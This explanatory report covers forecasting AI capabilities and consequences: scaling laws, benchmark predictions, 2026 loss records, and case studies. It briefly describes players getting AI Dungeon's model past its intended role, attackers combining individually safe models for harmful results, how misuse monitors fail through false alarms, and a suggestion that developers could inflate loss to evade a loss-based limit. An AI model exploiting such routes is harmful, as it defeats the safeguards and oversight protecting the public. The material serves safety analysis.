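N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no one can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from smaller training runs.

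Suppose E is 0.5, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and both exponents are 0.3. These values are invented for easy arithmetic. The loss is then 0.9. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes about 100 times the compute, because every token passes through the network. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, each of the two terms falls to 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.7. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss only to 0.6. Each increase halves the part of the loss above E, so the absolute gains shrink.

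Ganguli and colleagues report that such formulas fit measured losses with only tiny deviations, even when compute varies by several orders of magnitude. But the constants are easy to get wrong. An influential study from 2020 concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, and as a result, developers trained several early language models on too little data. A study from 2022 concluded that both should grow at the same rate.

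Lourie, Cho and colleagues blame much of the trouble on poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see one, but it was imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger models.

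A scaling law also assumes that the training method stays the same. Researchers can use it to estimate the loss a known method would reach with more compute, but not the loss developers will reach by a certain date, because that also depends on their spending and on new methods.

### From loss to benchmark scores

The next step, predicting task scores from loss, is much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 (39%), scores closely followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

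The result can also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. CoQA tests how well models answer questions in a conversation. When researchers measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on RedPajama, another web collection, seemed to improve faster on CoQA than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve faster.

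The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, so it may not hold for other models and tasks. Small differences in method can change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no trend appeared in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

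Researchers at Apple got better results by leaving loss out of the forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy, Q, directly from training compute, C:

```
−ln(Q) = K / C^r
```

K and r are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjusted Q so that guessing counted as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives the errors on some of their 12 benchmarks:

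| Benchmark | Type of task | Average error, percentage points | Average error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description continues | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| All 12 benchmarks | | 2.0 | 4.7% |

This shows that forecasts can work under good conditions. The researchers used the same mixture of training data throughout and, for these forecasts, 20 training tokens per parameter. When fitting the formula, they excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance. A developer whose small models all fail a task would therefore have nothing to fit, and those cases most concerned Ganguli and colleagues.

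### Other ways to forecast scores

Loss is a better guide when the training data stay fixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others, which found that models with the same loss had the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. This held even when the models differed in size, architecture or the way they divided text into tokens. A developer can therefore use loss to easily compare two designs. But the developer won't know which new capabilities a lower loss will bring, and the relationship between loss and capabilities may change when the next model uses different data.

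Another approach is to estimate the best score that a model could reach with further training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 open models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute would exceed. For models pretrained with 10^24 operations, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

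The researchers fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the limit kept rising because developers found better ways to train models after pretraining. The check covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it did not test whether the limits extend to larger models.

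A benchmark score records only whether a model solved each task, but a model that fails may still be close to succeeding. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, try to detect this by giving the model a written solution and examining its predictions at each token. One measure is how often the model ranks the solution's next token as the most likely, with extra weight on rare tokens. A model that often predicts the important steps may be close to solving the task on its own.

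The researchers tested combinations of 80 such measures on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks. On benchmarks not used to choose the combination, the predicted ranking of models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of 0.36. In a separate test, the method predicted accuracy later in training, after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods. The method needs good written solutions, so someone must first think of the task and have a person or a strong model solve it.

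### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models show no sign of it and larger models suddenly have it. Jason Wei and others described such abilities in 2022. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and others replied that apparent jumps can come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

The addition results show how this could happen. Suppose an answer has three digits, all of which must be right, and a mistake in one digit does not make mistakes in the others more likely. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy on each digit. This rise in per-digit accuracy is less abrupt but still large, and some of it is unsurprising because the model that scored 80% had more than 13 times as many parameters as the one that scored 8%.

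The same effect is stronger in a longer task. If a task has 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result, the p^t formula gives these success rates:

| Step accuracy | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A test that gave credit for each correct step would show a modest improvement, from 90% to 99%, while one that counted only completed tasks would show a leap from about 0.5% to 60%. The second test is harsher, but it may be closer to what a customer needs. If one wrong step in a payroll calculation means that staff receive the wrong pay, a system with 90% step accuracy is almost useless, while one with 99% could save a lot of work. The gradual improvement in step accuracy therefore produces a real jump in usefulness.

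Schaeffer's argument is therefore more useful as advice about measurement than as a reason to dismiss sudden changes. At 90% accuracy per step, a system that attempted 100 of these tasks would have about a 60% chance of failing them all. A developer who counted only completed tasks could easily conclude that the system lacked the ability, when measuring single steps would have shown that it was close to having it.

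However, the measurement has to be precise. A system with 98.5% step accuracy completes 47% of the tasks, and one with 99.5% completes 78%. A developer would need to check about 1,500 steps to estimate a step accuracy of 99% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. Real tasks are also harder to forecast because their steps differ in difficulty and agents can correct some of their mistakes.

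Gentler scoring does not remove every sudden improvement. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite research in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" under other measures. Krajewski and colleagues cite a study by Zhengxiao Du and others that links some sudden improvements to particular levels of loss. If a model begins to learn a task only below a certain loss, researchers may not be able to foresee the improvement by testing weaker models, however carefully they score the tests.

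### From scores to working systems

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score is not enough to predict how well a model will do real work. The scaffold can change the score considerably, and the benchmark may not check everything that users care about. SWE-bench, for example, uses automatic tests to decide whether a code change fixes a bug. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a METR note, which found that many changes passing these tests would not be accepted into the projects' main code.

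Suppose a forecaster expects an agent to pass 80% of such tests, give or take 4 points, and thinks a project would accept between half and three quarters of the changes that pass. The share of bugs with an acceptable fix could then be from 38% to 63%. Predicting the test score perfectly would only narrow that range to between 40% and 60%. Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from not knowing how many of the passing changes the project would accept.

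METR's time horizons express ability as a length of task, which should make them easier to relate to real work, but equal proportional increases in length are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend in time horizons could speed up or slow down for this reason alone.

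The estimates for single models are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human completion times affect the results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

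### The loss records of 2026

Leading developers rarely publish their models' losses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own software that the models had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. The last column converts each loss into a probability, using the calculation that Raschka describes:

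| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The right-hand column rises gradually, with no sign that a model would begin to make mathematical discoveries at 47%. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI also does not specify which capabilities it expects in the range from 0.68 to 0.70.

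The rate of improvement was also a surprise. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but would take about one year at the later rate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend make the recent rate between four and ten times the earlier one.

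This does not contradict scaling laws, which do not predict when a company will train larger models or improve its methods. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the simplest explanation, though not a certain one, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the delayed research and extra computing power all at once. If so, the rapid fall may partly reflect catching up, and could slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

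Some of the change might also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI used a small set of test data and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer could hide an improvement. Toby Ord has suggested that later models may do better partly because their training focused more on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found some evidence against this concern. Across 19 open models, losses on code, web text and other material were closely related, and using one rather than another did not change the main result.

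A larger problem is that loss and measured ability have often not changed together. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the models learned to reason at length and became much more capable. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, two indices that combine many test results, one from METR and one from the research organisation Epoch AI, showed no matching acceleration. Predictions based on loss alone would have been too low for the first period and perhaps too high for the second.

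METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of thought. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. This is only a hypothesis, and the indices could also be missing some recent progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

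Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped establish scaling laws in 2020 and was one of Ganguli's co-authors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own losses and explained why loss would be a poor basis for limits on AI development. Loss is useful for predicting a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing loss. A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

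Ivanov also suggests that developers could make their models' losses artificially high. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any test text that contains a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

Ivanov's study also gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, a formula using only the base model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in scores on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3-point annual rise among the best open models. If the same were true of leading closed models, even a strict limit on loss would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer so neatly, especially if developers responded by putting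 more effort into other methods.

### Averages and single tasks

Forecasts work best for averages over many tasks. Krajewski and colleagues describe how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on the HumanEval programming benchmark from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average improved smoothly, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

Averaging across tasks helps because errors in different directions cancel out. If a forecaster is typically wrong by 20 percentage points on each of 100 tasks, and the errors are independent, the error in the average is typically only 2 points. But averaging does not remove an error that affects every task. If a new training method raises all the scores by 10 points, a forecast that didn't account for the method will be 10 points too low, however many tasks it includes.

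Reasoning models may have sped up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time these models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of work. An average that has been easy to predict for years can therefore change pace when developers adopt a new method.

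Many safety decisions depend on a single capability, such as whether a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. An accurate forecast of the model's average score provides little reassurance about that capability. Developers can learn more by breaking the attack into steps and repeatedly measuring the model's accuracy on each step as training continues.

Developers can predict a new model's capabilities only if someone has thought to test for them. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 to play a role. Players found inputs that made the model discuss any subject they liked, so a game apparently built for one purpose gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

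## Predicting what people will do with a capable model

Suppose a developer could forecast perfectly what its next model will be able to do. It would still not know what people will do with the model. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Capabilities, tools and settings combine in more ways than anyone can test.
2. A use needs all of its parts, so one small advance can make many uses possible at once.
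3. Many people who work independently of the developer supply the missing parts.
4. People, firms and governments respond to the new uses, which changes the outcome.

### Too many combinations to test

Take 10 capabilities, such as translating or writing code, 20 tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and 50 settings, such as a clinic or a school. The table counts the possible uses before and after the model gains an eleventh capability:

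| What each use combines | 10 capabilities | 11 capabilities | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability, one tool, one setting | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| Two capabilities, one tool, one setting | 45,000 | 55,000 | 10,000 |
| Two capabilities, two tools, one setting | 427,500 | 522,500 | 95,000 |

A tester who spent one working day on each of the 10,000 simplest uses would need about 40 years. Software can run many tests at once, but someone still has to build a realistic version of each setting and decide what counts as harm there.

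Most of these combinations are useless, however, and an expert could rule out most of the list without testing anything. For example, nobody needs a model to translate poetry through a dental clinic's payment account. If only one in 1,000 simple uses is worth having, there are ten to find, and the eleventh capability adds one more.

Experts can only judge the uses they think of. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each would offend again, a task that developers do not normally build such models for. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American courts. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The researchers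 believe that nobody should use language models for this, and they found the ability only because they tested for it.

### Uses that wait for one missing part

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 simple uses would be valuable if they worked. Sixty already work, and the other 40 fail only because the model cannot recover from its own mistakes. Once it gains that one skill, all 40 will work too, and the number of valuable uses that work will rise by two thirds.

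Mathematics may work like this. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* reports that Tao, a leading mathematician, thinks a new style of mathematics becomes possible only when several parts of the work are automated together. A model that proposes strategies produces a flood of untested ideas if there is no way to verify them, but automatic checking makes the same proposals useful.

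But people often know what they want to use AI for before it is capable enough. Companies wanted to automate telephone support long before they could do it well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to match people at telephone banking by 2027. A forecaster could have listed many of the 40 waiting uses in advance, but could not have predicted when they would start to work.

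This objection is strongest when AI takes over existing work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares a software firm that uses AI to answer support requests with an entrepreneur who uses it to build a new product. The firm already has customers, a queue of requests and a standard for a good answer. The entrepreneur may have a working prototype within days, but still has to find out whether anyone wants it. Demand for the new product is much harder to predict.

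### Many independent builders

A developer can't ask everyone who might build on its model what they plan to do. Suppose 10,000 people experiment with the model, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a particular use within a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 63%. With 100,000 people, it is more than 99.99%. When many people build on a model, it is therefore easy to predict that someone will find a use, even though it is hard to predict who.

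A use also has to spread before it affects many people, and this usually takes years. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, a sudden gain in efficiency immediately reduces paid working hours by 4.6%. If the same gain spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to how firms have adopted AI, hours fall by only about 0.25% and recover after about seven years. Governments would have time to notice such a change and respond.

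These figures come from a simulation, and companies adopt some products faster than the simulated firms did. OpenAI, for example, made its Dots agents available to companies on its Enterprise plan by changing a default setting. More importantly, a harmful use may not need to spread, because one person can commit a serious fraud or cyberattack before the use appears in any statistics.

### How people respond

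A capability can have different consequences in two places because their governments respond differently. Nolla's prescribing system can operate in Utah because the state relaxed its rules, though it would be just as capable in a state that had not. Firms and individuals also respond. If people learn that a model can imitate a relative's voice, they may call the relative back before sending money, which would make the fraud less profitable.

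The total effect may still be predictable when the details are not. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a company doesn't need to know which search queries a model will improve if it can predict the average improvement. Forecasts of many separate events also tend to be right on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, in which the forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which matter most for predicting what people will do with a capable model.

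A response can also change the total. If one law bans a whole class of products, thousands of separate forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. Forecasters therefore need conditional forecasts, such as how many people would use a product if a government permitted it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

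### Mathematical research in 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Opinions about when AI would solve another varied widely:

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Traders in a small play-money market | AI solves a problem between 2025 and 2029 | 55% |
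| August–September 2025 | Experts on a forecasting panel | AI solves a problem, or substantially assists, by 2027 | 10% |
| November 2025 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AI solves the next problem to be solved | 38% |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus users | AI solves a problem independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median date of December 2035 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records | Someone solves one more problem by the end of the year | 10% |

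The market's forecast comes from *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, and the experts' forecast comes from *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Metaculus questions are isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and Metaculus's *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives the superforecasters' figure and reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found while working with Claude. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

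The same rapid progress made both events more likely, so they were not independent. If they had been, and both 10% forecasts had been accurate, both events would have happened only 1% of the time. Some of the experts' low answers also had little to do with AI's ability. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, and some panel members concluded that AI could hardly meet the early deadlines whatever it achieved. The stricter Metaculus question is still open because it requires both independent work by an AI system and a journal publication.

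These forecasts were mainly about capability, but the case also tests whether people could have predicted the consequences. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao thinks we are largely unprepared for the advent of LLMs*, Tao suggested in a 2023 essay that AI could be a trusted co-author in mathematical research by 2026 and that institutions would find it hard to adapt. The first prediction looks accurate, given how Alpöge worked with Claude.

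The form of the Riemann proof was harder to foresee. In March 2026 Tao explained that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that an attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet whether the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere. Someone who had known in 2025 that a model would prove the hypothesis might well have predicted a rush of new methods.

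The evidence that the proof is correct is very strong, because independent mathematicians checked it with several programs within a day. Its effect on the profession is much less certain. In March, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) described mathematicians wondering how far away they were from a world where AI could supply every proof. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, a blog post, expresses the fear that many early-career mathematicians will leave the profession within five years, but it is too early to test that prediction.

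### AI companions

People also foresaw that chatbots would become companions. Tao's 2023 essay mentioned AI tools that could act as compassionate conversationalists. In late 2025 the median expert in Tetlock and Karger's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) predicted that AI would provide daily companionship for 15% of American adults by 2030, up from about 6% at the time of the forecast.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. The survey counted any such use, not just daily use, so it doesn't show whether daily use has grown faster than the experts expected. If a fifth of these people used AI for companionship every day, the daily figure would be about 5%, roughly the earlier level. If three fifths did, it would be 16%, already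 above the forecast for 2030.

In detailed survey results from Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 66% of daily chatbot users were companion users, compared with 35% of those who used chatbots a few times a month. But these frequencies cover chatbot use for any purpose, so they do not establish how often people use chatbots for companionship. Someone who uses a chatbot for work every day might confide in it once a year.

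Descriptions of the trend therefore differ. The survey's report concludes that AI companions have "crossed an adoption threshold", while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls AI companionship "still niche". The Stanford report gives expert forecasts of 10% daily use by 2027 and 30% by 2040. It should be used with some care, because it also says experts forecast that AI will assist 80% of American work hours by 2030, while Tetlock and Karger give that forecast as 18%.

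This case gives some support to the view that totals are predictable, since experts expected growth and use is now common. It is little help in judging how companions affect their users. Stanford HAI reports that experts and the public both expect AI to harm personal relationships, but that is another forecast, not a measured effect.

### Call-centre work

Call centres are a good test of the claim that visible demand makes consequences predictable. The work is easy to describe, companies know what each call costs, and in 2022 researchers forecast that AI would match people at one version of the work within about five years. An observer could naturally have concluded that jobs would soon disappear, especially in the Philippines, where many people answer calls for foreign companies.

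The effect on jobs also depends on costs and on how companies respond. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm automates a task only when the full cost of an acceptable result, including human review and correction, is no more than the cost of having a person do it. Suppose a call takes $4 of an American agent's time or $1 of a Filipino agent's. An AI system needs $1 of computing power per call and a tenth of the usual staff time for review:

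| Location of staff | Cost with a person | Cost with AI and review |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.00 | $1.40 |
| Philippines | $1.00 | $1.10 |

A company with American staff would automate, but one with staff in Manila would not. If the computing cost fell to 50 cents, AI would be cheaper than staff in both places. Even then, jobs would not necessarily fall in proportion to the calls automated. If AI handled half of all calls but lower prices led companies to offer telephone support to twice as many customers, human agents would have as many calls as before.

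The evidence on jobs so far is weak. Esposito and Zhang examined American data up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses. They note that either slow adoption or AI having no effect would produce this result. The data cover many industries, so a change in call centres alone could be hard to see. The data also leave out the Philippines, so they would not show the job losses if an American company replaced its agents in Manila with AI.

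Knowing what AI could do was therefore not enough to predict who would lose work, or when. Early figures from one country would not be enough either, because companies can move calls between countries as well as automate them.

### Misuse of models in combination

The same problem affects safety tests. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each seems safe by itself. In one group of tests, a pair of models produced the harmful result 43% of the time, while neither did so more than about 3% of the time alone. The stronger model's safeguards did not fail, and it never had to produce anything harmful.

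The exact rates are out of date because the researchers used models from 2024 or earlier, and they depend on another model's judgment of the results. But the difference was large, and success generally rose as the models improved. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) later found a related weakness in tests of single requests, which can miss misuse spread over many sessions.

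Some evaluators have begun to test more than one model at a time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 study that tested beginners on biosecurity questions, comparing those who had access to several leading models with those who had only internet search. This design measures what people can do with all the help available to them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that evaluations should also study how models, software and organisations affect one another along the supply chain.

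Testing a single model is still useful because it can show that the model is dangerous by itself, but a passing result applies only to that model used alone. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, because another company's release can create a new risk even if the first model hasn't changed. Developers can't test every combination. If 50 other models are available, a new one can form 50 pairs and 1,225 groups of three. Developers have to choose the most likely combinations, such as those with the strongest models that anyone can download.

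### Acting when foresight is weak

Developers who can't predict every use can still prepare for surprises. Four common methods catch different problems:

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with several scaffolds | Abilities that one scaffold hides | Uses that nobody thought to test, and scaffolds that don't exist yet |
| Safety margins | Moderate gains from later scaffolds or training | Gains larger than the margin, and harm that needs little capability |
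| Release in stages | Common faults, and unexpected uses by early users | Rare faults, and uses that appeal to other kinds of people |
| Monitoring after release | Uses that nobody predicted | Harm too quick to stop, and activity the developer can't see |

The right size for a safety margin is hard to determine. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed differed so much in their effects that a margin sized for a typical enhancement would be too small for the one with the largest effect. A very large margin would be safer but would delay many harmless uses.

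Releasing a model in stages gives its developer useful but limited evidence about how people will use it. If none of the first 10,000 users misuses a product in a certain way, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 people like them would do so. Among 100 million users, that could still mean up to 30,000 people. Later users may also differ from the first ones, who often pay more or apply for early access.

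Monitoring covers so much activity that false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of harmful requests but also 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a billion requests, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag about a million. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, so the developer would need further checks before blocking anyone. Misuse that involves several companies' models is even harder to detect because each company sees only its own part.

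Staged release and monitoring also require the developer to keep control of the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded or see how they use them. It has to rely mainly on tests and safety margins, which it must choose before it knows what people will do with the model.

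## What makes a technology general-purpose

A developer cannot foresee most uses of its model, because other people invent them. The same was true of electricity and the computer, which economists call general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its usual meaning in a 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* They set three criteria:

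- wide use, meaning that many industries use the technology
- continued improvement, long after its introduction
- complementary invention, meaning that the fields that use the technology develop new products, methods or ways of organising work around it

### Electricity, the shipping container and the bicycle

Electricity easily meets all three criteria. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* describes how it changed factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central shaft drove the machines, and those that needed the most power had to be close to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Much of the benefit came from this new layout, which someone had to invent separately. Other inventors used electricity for refrigerators, radios and eventually computers.

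It is less clear whether the shipping container is a general-purpose technology. Almost every industry sends goods in these standard steel boxes, and companies have redesigned ports, cranes and supply chains around them. The box has barely changed since the industry agreed on standard sizes in the 1960s, but the ships have grown much larger. The first successful container ship carried 58 boxes in 1956, while the largest now hold the equivalent of more than 24,000 twenty-foot boxes. The container therefore meets the second criterion only if the technology is defined as the whole system of boxes, ships and cranes.

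The container system also has only one use, carrying goods. Bekar and colleagues offer a narrow definition that requires many uses and a broad one that requires only wide use across the economy. They prefer the broad one, which includes railways and the three-masted sailing ship. By the same reasoning, it would include the container system.

The bicycle does not qualify under either definition. Millions of people ride one, but few industries depend on bicycles to make or deliver anything. A hospital whose nurses cycle to work, for example, treats its patients the same way as before. Bicycle makers improved tyres and bearings that car makers later used, but these were parts of the bicycle that found other uses, not inventions by the fields that used bicycles.

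### How each side's inventions help the other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has a developer of the core technology and many application makers. The developer chooses how much to improve the technology, and each application maker chooses how much to invest in its own field. Investment by either side raises the return on investment by the other.

In the earlier example of a payroll calculation with many steps, nobody has much reason to build a product on a system that gets each step right 90% of the time. At 99%, adding checks to make it reliable may be worth the expense. Sales of the product then bring the developer more revenue, which makes the next improvement more attractive.

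But each side considers only its own gain. Suppose an improvement would cost the developer $10 million and earn it $6 million, while application makers would gain $8 million. The improvement is worth $14 million in total, $4 million more than it costs, but the developer does not make it because it would lose $4 million.

Application makers have the same problem. A company that works out how to use a model in tax offices pays for the experiments, but the model's developer gains from the extra use, and rivals can copy the idea. Other industries may also gain if revenue from tax offices pays for an improvement to the model that helps hospitals too. The company has no reason to count these benefits to others when it decides how much to spend.

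Sometimes each side also waits for the other. In an invented example, improving the model costs $10 million and building a new application for it costs $5 million. The improvement brings the developer $12 million if the application exists and $6 million if it does not. The application brings its maker $9 million with the improved model and $3 million with the old one.

| What happens | Developer's profit | Application maker's profit |
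|---|---|---|
| Neither invests | 0 | 0 |
| Only the developer invests | −$4 million | 0 |
| Only the application maker invests | 0 | −$2 million |
| Both invest | $2 million | $4 million |

The developer and the application makers would both profit if they invested together, but either would lose money by investing alone. A credible announcement of what the next model will do could solve this problem, but it would not solve the earlier one, in which the developer loses money whatever the application makers do.

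Underinvestment here means spending less than the total benefit would justify, so AI companies can spend enormous sums and still underinvest. The argument leaves out harm to other people. If the improvement that costs $10 million helped criminals commit $5 million of fraud, its total value would fall to $9 million and it would not be worth making. Competition can also push spending too high, because some of the revenue a developer hopes to gain would come from its rivals.

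### Contracts, integration and public purchase

In the example with a total gain of $14 million, application makers could pay the developer to make the improvement. Any payment between $4 million and $8 million would leave both sides better off. With a payment of $6 million, each side would gain $2 million.

Such a contract is much harder to arrange with many companies. Suppose eight application makers would gain $1 million each, and the developer asks each for $750,000. Six payments would cover the developer's loss, so a company that expects the others to pay can refuse and still benefit. The developer also cannot sign a contract with people who have not yet thought of their applications. It can instead charge more for access to the improved model, but the higher price will discourage some uses.

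A company that owns both the model and the applications would count the full $14 million and make the improvement. OpenAI is partly in this position, since it develops both its models and Dots. But if the developer owned only half of the applications by value, it would count $10 million and break even. Integration can also discourage outsiders from building a product if they expect the model's developer to copy it.

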